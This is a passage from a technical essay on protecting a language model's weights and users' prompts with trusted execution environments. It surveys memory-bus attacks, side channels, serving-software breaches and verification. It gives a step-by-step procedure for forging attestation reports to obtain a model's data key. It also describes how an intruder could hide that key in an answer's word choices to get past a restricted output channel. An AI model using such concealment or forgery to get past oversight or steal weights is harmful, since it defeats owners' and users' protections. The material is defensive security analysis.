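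The counter in the last column would prevent both attacks, and Intel's original SGX for PCs had something similar. According to *Obelix*, a 2025 paper on side channels, keeping a fresh value for every block works for a small protected memory but is unworkable for the many gigabytes a VM needs. Intel dropped this protection when it raised SGX's memory limit from 512 MB to 1 TB. Speed was another reason, since a server's encryption has to keep up with hundreds of gigabytes per second, as the test equipment maker Keysight (2025) notes.

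### Listening to the memory bus

WireTap, disclosed in September 2025, used this weakness to steal an SGX attestation key from servers with older DDR4 memory. A month later, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) extended the attack to DDR5, which current servers use. The researchers built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

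The researchers mainly targeted an Intel program that certifies the quoting enclave, which signs attestation reports for both SGX and TDX. The program does so with a key that Intel has certified for that chip. To sign, it looks up values in a table, and each lookup depends on a small piece of the secret key. The researchers matched the encrypted traffic against a dictionary of ciphertexts, worked out which values the program had used, and recovered the key from a single signing operation. The machine was fully patched, and Intel's status for it was "UpToDate".

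With this key, they could certify their own signing key and forge any SGX or TDX report on any computer. They also presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different machine as if it came from their own. This let them run GPU workloads, including the front end of a language model service, outside any TEE while passing both attestation checks.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a standard cryptographic library, running inside a SEV-SNP VM. Ciphertext hiding didn't prevent this, because it restricts only the hypervisor and doesn't protect the memory bus. They don't report stealing an AMD attestation key, but a server's private TLS key is also a signing key, and stealing it is the difficult step in the relay attack on attested TLS.

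### Interfering with memory

Battering RAM, an attack on DDR4 servers disclosed at about the same time as WireTap, uses an interposer that costs about $50 to redirect protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the interposer behaves normally while the server starts and begins redirecting addresses only later, so AMD's memory test at boot does not detect it. In a talk abstract, De Meulemeester (2026) says the attack could read and write SGX memory, extract the key that underlies SGX's attestation, and forge attestation reports on up-to-date SEV-SNP systems.

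DDR5's different command format makes this redirection impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an interposer that makes a memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it, so the old contents stay in place. The interposer costs less than $200 and takes minutes to install. The attacker does everything else in software, so no further visits are needed.

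On TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to take over page tables, which determine what memory a VM can reach. Intel's firmware clears each new table by writing empty entries to it. If those writes disappear, the table keeps whatever the attacker left there beforehand, and the attacker's own VM can then reach any address in the server's memory. This gave the researchers two results:

- **Reading another VM.** They switched a victim's VM into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and put the original data back. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. This works in TDX's default memory protection mode.
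- **Forging a measurement.** They gave a malicious VM the launch measurement of a trusted one, and the firmware then issued a valid report for it. This also works in TDX's optional stronger mode, which adds an authentication tag to memory. The tag doesn't help because an old value still has its own valid tag.

De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop also interferes with VMs on AMD, but they demonstrated the forged attestation only on Intel.

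| Attack | Memory | What the device does | Main result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Listens | SGX attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Access to SGX memory, forged SEV-SNP reports | About $50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Listens | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX, program keys on SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Drops writes | Access to TDX memory, forged TDX measurements | Under $200 |

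An attacker would have difficulty stealing the model's weights just by listening to encrypted memory traffic. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, or eight 2-byte weights, and eight weights have too many possible combinations of values for the attacker to build a dictionary matching ciphertexts to plaintexts. The 32-byte data key or an attestation key would be a better target. With DDRop's debug mode, the attacker could copy the data key from the VM's memory.

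### One stolen key and the 140 GB model

Stealing an attestation key is worse than breaking into one VM because the thief can use the key anywhere. If the owner's key service accepts the approved measurement from any up-to-date Intel server, a thief can fake that measurement with a key taken from another such server, even if the owner's rented servers are in a guarded building and nobody tampers with them.

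1. An attacker buys a similar server and extracts its key in private.
2. The attacker obtains a copy of the encrypted weights, for example from a badly protected storage bucket.
3. An ordinary program on the attacker's computer generates a key pair and asks the key service for the data key. The service replies with a nonce.
4. The program writes a false TDX report with the approved measurement, debugging off, and a hash of the nonce and its own public key. It signs the report using the stolen key.
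5. The key service finds a valid signature, current firmware and the right measurement. It encrypts the data key to the attacker's public key and sends it.
6. The attacker decrypts all 140 GB.

The nonce doesn't help, because the attacker receives it before writing the report. Keeping the measurement secret would help little, and the owner may have published it in a transparency log anyway. If the service also requires GPU evidence, the attacker can forward it from a real GPU, as Chuang and colleagues did, because the software that should tie the two reports together isn't running.

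The attacker does need permission to contact the key service, so a login requirement is still worthwhile.

A user's app is exposed in the same way. If it accepts reports from any genuine chip, an attacker who can redirect its connection can send it a forged report and read the user's prompts.

The attacker can change everything in the report except the identifier of the chip the key was stolen from, which is in Intel's certificate for that key. *TEE Anchor* relies on this identifier. If the owner has eight servers and the key service accepts only those eight chips, a key from the attacker's own server is useless, and the attacker would need physical access to one of the eight.

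### Whose job is physical security?

Intel and AMD both say that their products don't protect against these attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the move to DDR5 doesn't change its position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations. Intel says in a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities".

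The researchers object that customers buy confidential computing to protect their data from the cloud provider, which has physical access. Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs depend on the operator for physical security, while many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator.

The researchers have a stronger argument than the vendors. TEE.fail and WireTap eavesdrop on the memory bus, an attack the Confidential Computing Consortium counts as in scope, so a customer who had read the Consortium's description could reasonably have expected protection. The vendors did state the limits of their protection in advance, and full memory encryption still protects against simpler physical attacks, such as removing a memory module and reading it elsewhere.

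The likelihood of such an attack depends on where the server is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. A stranger is unlikely to get in with an interposer. De Meulemeester and colleagues are more concerned about technicians with access to the racks, people who tamper with servers in transit, and governments that compel access.

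The post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* also treats compelled access as a serious threat, citing more than 11,000 US national security letters in 2023. However, these letters are secret demands for records, which are very different from orders to tamper with a server. The post also suggests that a government could obtain chip keys from Intel or AMD, but describes this as speculative.

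### Lists of permitted machines and proof of location

The simplest defence is a list of trusted chips, which an owner with their own servers can adopt immediately. In *TEE Anchor*, the owner signs a certificate for each chip's identifier. Checking the certificate added about 5 milliseconds to attestation in the prototype, and the owner can revoke a machine without waiting for the chip maker.

Renting makes this harder. The cloud company decides which machine a VM runs on, and a server that restarts on an unlisted chip gets no key. The owner either has to rent particular machines or get the cloud company to vouch for all of its own. Several schemes do the latter, or something close to it:

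| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | SEV-SNP | Not intended for other owners |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX | New, and few operators have adopted it |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a security chip in the server | Prototype on TDX | Slower, and adds the security chip's own flaws |
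| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Independent people who inspect the machine | Machines in its registry | Inspecting each processor doesn't scale |

These schemes show that somebody the verifier trusts has claimed the machine. None of them measures where a server is, though people often call them proof of location.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) designed the third scheme in *Proof of Cloud*. It links the VM's attestation report to evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip certified by the cloud company. This stops an operator from combining a report from one machine with a certificate from another. According to *TEE Anchor*, fetching the TPM's evidence takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, which hardly matters for a server that requests its key once a week.

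The Ritual engineer's post found that Amazon and Microsoft sign evidence that a machine is theirs, but that Google did not do so for its ordinary confidential VMs. Anyone with a TDX server could therefore start Google's published firmware on it and get a report that looked as if it came from Google. Google was reportedly working on a fix. The post says Intel had not yet released tools for its ownership scheme, but *TEE Anchor*, from September 2026, reports that Intel now ships them with its attestation software.

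All of these schemes assume that whoever vouches for the machine will keep attackers away from it. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more from being caught than it could gain from an attack. This is a sensible argument about the company, but a bribed technician has different incentives. The argument also doesn't help a company whose secret model runs on a hospital's own servers, since the hospital can truthfully prove that it owns the machine.

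### Detecting tampering

Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow the memory bus down, so an operator who monitored the bus speed might have noticed one. DDRop runs at full speed, so this monitoring wouldn't reveal it. Battering RAM shows that checking memory only at start-up isn't enough either, since an interposer can stay inactive until the check is over.

Physical measures are more promising. An operator can seal the server's case, record who opens it, and inspect the memory modules after maintenance. The Proof of Cloud Alliance's registration process can include tamper-evident radio tags, and the alliance plans to add continuous monitoring, but only inspections by human witnesses were in place when the Ritual engineer wrote. If an alarm goes only to the operator, the model's owner still has to trust the operator to report it.

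Ideally, the key service would stop accepting a machine once its seal was broken. An attacker could still steal any data key already in the machine's memory by reading it before then.

### Encryption with integrity and freshness

The underlying problem is in the processor's memory encryption, and a better design would solve it. Each block of memory would need three things:

- A counter that increases with every write and feeds into the encryption, so that the same data never gives the same ciphertext twice.
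- An authentication tag that covers the data, its address and the counter.
- A way to stop an attacker from restoring an old block together with its old counter and tag.

The third requires the most overhead. The chip doesn't have room for a counter for every block of memory, so the processor keeps the counters in main memory and protects them with a tree of hashes or tags, with only the root on the chip. When the processor reads a block, it checks a path up the tree until it reaches a value that is already trusted.

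If every 64-byte block has its own counter and each node in the tree covers eight nodes below it, protecting 512 MB takes a tree with about 8 levels, and protecting 1 TB takes about 12. With 8 bytes for each counter and 8 for each tag, the 1 TB server would need another 250 GB of memory to store them. Caching parts of the tree on the chip avoids many checks, and grouping counters reduces the storage, but a server that reads memory unpredictably would still slow down.

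The encryption itself need not add much delay. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) describes how counter mode lets an AI chip prepare the keystream while it waits for data from memory, leaving only a quick XOR once the data arrives. AES-GCM uses the same technique for the encrypted weights.

Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with microcode, so those processors will never get this protection. *TEE Anchor* also describes waiting for new hardware as unrealistic, and notes that Intel dropped the PC version of SGX partly because of its performance.

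### RAND's physical protection requirement

Current Intel and AMD servers don't meet RAND's SL4 condition on physical attacks, by the vendors' own account. A chip list and a guarded building reduce the number of people who could carry out an attack, but the TEE remains just as vulnerable to anyone who gets past these measures.

For an ordinary commercial model, that may be good enough. Requiring a listed chip stops an attacker with a second-hand server, and few criminals could get an interposer into a major cloud company's data centre. The state-backed groups that SL4 is meant to stop can recruit a technician or intercept a delivery, and DDRop needs only a few minutes with the server. An owner worried about these groups should keep the model on machines in a building the owner controls, with two people present whenever anyone opens a server. The owner would then rely on guards and procedures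 to stop physical attacks, and on the TEE only to stop attacks through software.

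## What a correctly attested workload can still leak

The example server can leak users' prompts, and sometimes information about the model's weights, even if it stands in a guarded building, runs current firmware and sends a true attestation report. These leaks can happen without anyone breaking the TEE's isolation. Some come through side channels, such as memory access patterns, timing and message sizes. Others come from the approved program itself, which may have a bug or write secrets to a log.

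### Recovering prompts from memory accesses

A confidential VM shares the processor's caches with the host, which also manages the VM's memory pages. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, used this to recover prompts from language models running in Intel TDX. Their tool works like this:

1. The host temporarily blocks the VM's access to a group of memory pages, which TDX allows.
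2. When the VM tries to use a blocked page, the processor pauses the VM and hands control to the host, which learns which page it was.
3. The host checks which 64-byte pieces of memory the VM has recently used. One way is to time a read of the same physical address. The host can't see the contents, but the read takes longer if the VM's copy is in the cache.
4. The host records the addresses, unblocks the page and lets the VM continue.

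Addresses alone are enough to identify words in a tokenizer. To convert text into tokens, it looks up each piece of text in a table that a public hash function divides into buckets, and it checks the entries in a bucket one by one. A table with six entries might look like this:

| Bucket | Entries, in the order the program checks them |
|---|---|
| 1 | pain, loan |
| 2 | chest, my |
| 3 | bank, severe |

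When the program looks for "my", it reads "chest" and then "my" in bucket 2, and stops. When it looks for "chest", it stops after one entry. A host that sees two entries read in bucket 2, then one in bucket 2, then one in bucket 1 can conclude that the prompt was "my chest pain".

Hornetz and colleagues tested the attack on the tokenizers of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and report that it reliably recovered prompts from a single trace. An attacker normally gets only one trace, because a user normally sends a prompt only once. The attack affected all three generations of Intel server processors they tested. The GPU's confidential mode doesn't prevent this, because the CPU tokenizes the prompt before the GPU receives anything.

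The researchers also monitored embedding lookups, in which the model fetches a row of numbers for each token. A row of 8,192 two-byte numbers takes up 16 KB, or four memory pages, so page tracking alone could identify the token. On the example server, this lookup would normally run on the GPU, where the host could not observe it.

The weights are much less exposed to this attack than the prompts. A standard language model reads all its weights in the same order whatever the prompt is, so the access pattern reveals almost nothing about their values. The attack did recover an AES key from a program that encrypts using lookup tables, but modern libraries use the processor's built-in AES instructions, which don't use lookup tables.

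### Whose job is it to fix the tokenizer?

The researchers notified Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds that software inside the TEE can prevent such attacks by following Intel's guidance on side channels. Intel's threat model for TDX excludes attacks through shared hardware such as caches.

Intel is right that software can fix this, but the owner of the example model didn't write the tokenizer and probably has no tool for finding such leaks. Developers of text-processing libraries have had little reason to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets, as developers of cryptographic libraries routinely do.

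The most direct fix is a table whose access pattern is the same for every word. A simple version reads every entry on every lookup. With 128,000 entries of 64 bytes each, a lookup reads 8.2 MB, which takes about 0.4 milliseconds at 20 GB/s. A thousand lookups take about 0.4 seconds. Hornetz and colleagues built a data-oblivious table for Llama 3.2's full vocabulary and found the extra time acceptable, since inference still takes much longer than tokenization.

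One proposed defense is a monitor inside the VM that looks for unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses. By the time it raises an alarm, the host may already have part of the prompt. A future processor could label cached data with its encryption key, which would stop cache probes but not page tracking.

Cybernetica's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025) recommends turning off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a processor core. This closes other side channels but doesn't stop one of TDXRay's cache probes, which works from a different core. If the owner also controls the users' app, it might be cheaper to tokenize prompts on the user's device and send only encrypted token numbers to the TEE.

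Hornetz and colleagues tested only TDX, and their methods depend on Intel features. Other researchers have demonstrated cache attacks on AMD's SEV, so switching to AMD does not solve the problem.

### Timing attacks by other users

Ordinary customers can exploit some side channels. An inference engine often keeps its intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way, so the second answer starts sooner. *Spill The Beans* (2025) describes earlier attacks in which one user sends guesses at another user's prompt and times the responses. A fast response means the guess was right, so the attacker can extend it and try again.

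Giving each user a separate cache stops this, but the server then has to repeat work for text that many users share, such as a long system prompt. An owner can avoid most of that extra work by sharing the cache only for text that isn't secret.

### Recovering weights from encrypted memory

In 2024, a hostile host could learn about a model's weights from its encrypted memory. AMD's memory encryption is deterministic, and a hypervisor could read the ciphertext. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the pattern of repeated ciphertexts produced by a running neural network to generate weights for a working substitute. The attack did not require knowledge of the network's structure or any suitable input data. It generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, which were not exact copies of the originals but reached 77–97% accuracy in tests.

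The attack now poses little threat to the example model, because AMD's ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, and a 70-billion-parameter model's calculations take place in GPU memory, behind the GPU's firewall. An owner who serves a small model on a CPU should still make sure ciphertext hiding is on.

A newer risk comes from designs that keep only part of the model in a TEE and send the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU. The TEE scrambles the weights and hides each input x by adding secret noise n. For a weight matrix W, it recovers the right answer with

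W(x + n) − Wn = Wx

Computing Wn for fresh noise takes as much work as computing Wx, so these designs prepare some noise in advance and reuse it. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) shows that the reuse reveals the secrets, much as a repeated nonce does in AES-GCM. The attack recovered one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes, so all 32 layers would take a little over three hours at that rate. The paper reports that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters, so a confidential GPU is worth its overhead.

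### What encrypted traffic reveals

Anyone who can watch the network between a user and the server, such as an internet provider, can't read encrypted messages but can measure their size and timing. Chat services usually send each token as soon as the model produces it, so the size of each message reveals the length of a token. If the answer is "You may have diabetes", the observer sees four messages carrying 3, 4, 5 and 9 characters, counting the spaces.

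In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used token lengths to read encrypted answers, and found the weakness in many services, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's. Hiding the length of each token is not enough to prevent leaks. *Can data be stolen from a language model via a side channel?* summarises later experiments with 28 models, in which classifiers used packet sizes and timing to tell, at significant rates of success, whether a conversation was about a chosen sensitive topic.

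An observer learns less from a classifier when the topic is rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are about the topic, and the classifier finds 90 of them but also flags 1% of the rest. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 10,090 conversations it flags are about the topic. Such a classifier is no use for mass surveillance, but it could help someone who is already watching one person and sees many of that person's conversations.

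The table compares countermeasures for an answer of 500 tokens, or about 2 KB of text, generated at 50 tokens per second.

| Countermeasure | What it hides | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pad every token to 32 bytes | Token lengths | 16 KB of text instead of 2 KB |
| Send a message of fixed size every half-second | Token lengths, and the timing of individual tokens | Up to half a second of delay |
| Send the whole answer at once | The same | The user waits ten seconds |
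| Also pad the answer to one of a few standard lengths | Most information about its total length | More traffic, especially for short answers |

Fixed messages every half-second seem the best choice for a chat service. The padding has to happen inside the TEE, before encryption.

### A bug in the serving program

The TEE protects the serving program from the host, but nothing protects one part of the program from another. The same process typically holds the weights, the GPU session keys and the prompts of every user it is currently answering. A bug in the model server, in a parser for uploaded images or in any library they use can therefore expose all of these. An attacker may be able to exploit such a bug from an ordinary user account, without controlling the host.

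Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code on the servers of NEAR AI, a company that sells confidential inference. The servers used SGLang, a popular open-source inference engine. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that SGLang has an administrative route for updating weights, which can execute data it receives as code. Administrators are supposed to protect this route with a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. A second bug, in the company's own proxy, let the attacker reach an administrative route from outside.

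NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that an intruder on a server inside a TEE could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. From there the intruder reached systems outside the TEE and downloaded account details for about 100 users and chat histories from 18 AI agents. The company says that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". The attestation reports would not have shown this break-in or any other that happens after launch.

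### Settings that attestation doesn't cover

The approved program can also leak data because of something it reads after launch. Trail of Bits audited Meta's Private Processing before its release and found that the system loaded environment variables from a file that the measurement didn't cover. A malicious insider could have set `LD_PRELOAD`, a Linux variable that makes a program load an extra library when it starts, and used that library to log every message. Meta now rejects dangerous variables and allows only a limited set of characters in the others.

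The auditors found a similar problem in the ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware is present. A hostile hypervisor could have described a fake device and had the VM's own kernel give it access to protected memory. Meta's new boot loader checks the tables. Trail of Bits says developers would have caught many of its 28 findings if they had tested how the system responds to malicious input.

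Encryption can fail in the same way when a setting is sent outside the encrypted part of a message. Venice, a company that resells confidential inference, used a message format that put the key for encrypting the model's answer in an unprotected header. Venice's server rewrote that header on every request, so an insider there could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews had missed this flaw since March, including one by Miller, who reports it.

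*Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes an audit of six TEE-based inference systems that found nine recurring types of failure. In some cases, verification passed even though the server was running a different model from the one requested, or even though there was no evidence that the CPU and GPU had worked on the same request.

### Debug modes and logs

A program's own debug mode is separate from the hardware debugging that the attestation report covers. In 2026 the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI companies and watched for anyone who used them. After the results came out in November, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reported that the company, which passes users' requests on to other companies' models, had dropped three providers and stopped listing 125 endpoints as keeping no data, some only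 as a precaution.

According to Miller, one of the three was apparently Phala, which offers only TEE-based inference. The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a different, earlier incident in June, in which a flaw in the company's cloud interface let an attacker add a start-up script to some customers' confidential VMs. The script may have read those customers' decrypted environment variables.

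Logs are a more ordinary source of leaks. NEAR AI's logs exposed two customers' access keys. Security features can also retain data. Kang notes that a security system at the Chinese AI company MiniMax saved links from prompts and opened them later, even for requests that were supposed to leave no record.

The owner of the example model should compile debug features out of the production image, not just turn them off with a setting. The owner should also compile out crash dumps, because a dump of the serving program's memory can contain prompts and keys. These changes will make faults in production harder to diagnose, so engineers need a separate test server with harmless data.

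### Model files that run code

A model file can also give an attacker a way into the TEE. A file in Python's pickle format can specify a function and its arguments, and Python calls that function while loading the file. Many public models also come with Python code that defines unusual layers or prepares the input. The widely used Transformers library downloads and runs this code if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`.

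*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) found about 45,000 repositories with custom loading code on five model-sharing platforms. Nearly 37,000 were on Hugging Face, the largest of the five, where they made up 1.74% of models. An attacker could publish a malicious copy of a popular model, take over a trusted author's account, or alter the files on their way to the user.

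The security scanner Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but most of its findings were minor, such as the use of assert statements. Another scanner, Semgrep, flagged 4.6%, and its most common finding was unsafe loading of files such as pickles. These figures measure exposure to attacks rather than attacks that occurred.

Custom code is a particular problem in a TEE because it is loaded with the weights, after the launch measurement. An attacker who changes it can run their own code in the same TEE as users' prompts without changing that measurement. The owner should copy any code the model needs into the measured image, where the build record covers it, and leave `trust_remote_code` off.

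The safest format for the weights is one that can't contain instructions. A safetensors file starts with a short header that gives each matrix's name, number type, dimensions and position, and the rest is plain numbers. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 two-byte numbers, the header should give a length of 134,217,728 bytes, and the loader can reject the file if it doesn't. The format doesn't prevent an attacker from altering the numbers, so the program still has to check the signed manifest.

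### Copying a model through its answers

No TEE can prevent a model from being copied through its answers, because the model has to give answers to be useful. A competitor can send a large number of prompts and train another model on the replies. A million answers of 500 tokens each would cost $5,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. The imitation will have different weights and will probably be worse on tasks the prompts didn't cover, but it may still be good enough for the competitor.

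Answers can also reveal some of the weights exactly. A language model's last layer turns a short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a tiny model has three tokens, and three prompts produce these scores:

| Prompt | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Third | 0 | 6 | 6 |

If a model scores three tokens and token C's score is always the sum of the other two, the last layer must compute all three scores from only two internal numbers. The pattern also shows how the layer combines those two numbers, apart from the choice of units and axes. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20.

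With a hidden size of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that layer has about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the example model. Cryptographers have recovered every weight only in far smaller networks, usually with access to their raw outputs. The owner can make both kinds of attack harder by returning text without token scores.

Limits on the number of requests also help against imitation, but users can get around them by opening several accounts. Services usually look for suspicious patterns in the prompts, which the owner can't read if the TEE works as intended. The detector has to run inside the TEE, in code that users can inspect, and report only a warning or a count, so that the owner can watch for imitation without exposing users' prompts.

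### Smaller images and restricted traffic

Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty base image, adding only the libraries the program needs, and auditing those. This removes shells and other tools an intruder could use. The approach has limited value for a GPU server, which still needs the inference engine, the numerical libraries and Nvidia's drivers. Removing the unused administrative route from the engine would have stopped the attack on NEAR AI, but a smaller base image wouldn't have.

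Their design also gives the enclave a single predefined channel to the outside. Restricting that channel makes it difficult to steal the weights directly. At RAND's illustrative limit of about 220 bytes per second, sending out 140 GB of weights would take about 20 years. But a 1,000-token prompt of about 4 KB would take less than 20 seconds, and the model's 32-byte data key would take less than a second.

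An intruder in the serving program could hide the data key in a normal answer. Each choice between two equally suitable words can carry one bit, so 256 such choices are enough for a 256-bit key. The program should therefore erase the data key as soon as it has decrypted the weights. Decrypting prompts and parsing files in separate processes would also limit what a single bug exposes.

### Audits

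Publishing the software helps only if outsiders examine it for flaws, and they can still miss some. Volunteer reviewers at teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, noted in August that SGLang's administrative routes had no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy protected those routes. They missed both the route that could run code and the flaw in the proxy.

Professional audits are deeper but cover less. Much of NEAR AI's and Phala's software is built on dstack, an open-source system for running containers in TEEs. For zkSecurity (2025), two consultants spent about three weeks examining parts of dstack, not including the library that handles certificates. Miller knows of no other professional audit of this software. An audit also applies only to the version the auditors saw, so it soon goes out of date if the owner releases new code every week.

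### What machine-checked proofs establish

Formal verification uses a computer to check a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. Unlike a test, a proof covers every input within its stated limits. Such proofs have usually taken experts years to write.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes proofs that its model Claude wrote, in a project with the company Theorem, about 123 open-source libraries that Google already tests by fuzzing. Claude turned the existing tests into formal statements and proved that the tests would pass on every permitted input. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow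 in libexpat, which reads XML files.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees apply to particular entry points in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. They are therefore narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. The example server has an Intel or AMD processor, which runs different machine code, so its owner can't assume the proofs apply to it.

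Kang's project, Confine, aims at confidentiality more directly. It has produced two verified inference programs, Verity and Bastion.

| Work | Program | What the proof establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 test entry points in 123 libraries | For any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion | Code the tests don't reach, side channels, and whether the program logs secrets |
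| Verity | A server for Qwen3-0.6B | A successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns through that client's encrypted channel | Other models and engines |
| Bastion | llama2.c, an existing inference program, with any weights in the Llama-2-7B layout | The program can't create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private pipe | Whether the answer is correct, and what happens at the other end of the pipe |

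Verity proves a stricter property than memory safety. If a server reuses memory, one patient's medical record could influence the next user's answer even though every memory access is valid. Verity's proof rules this out, but Anthropic's proofs don't address it. Anthropic's proofs also wouldn't have prevented the attack on NEAR AI, where a feature of the engine allowed it to run the attacker's code. They would be most useful for the small libraries that parse images, documents and compressed files from strangers.

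Attestation makes such proofs more useful because a user can check that the server is running the exact program the proof describes. Such proofs are still far from feasible for the example model's serving program, mainly because of the amount of code rather than the number of weights. A proof about the whole server would have to cover the inference engine, its numerical libraries and Nvidia's closed-source drivers.
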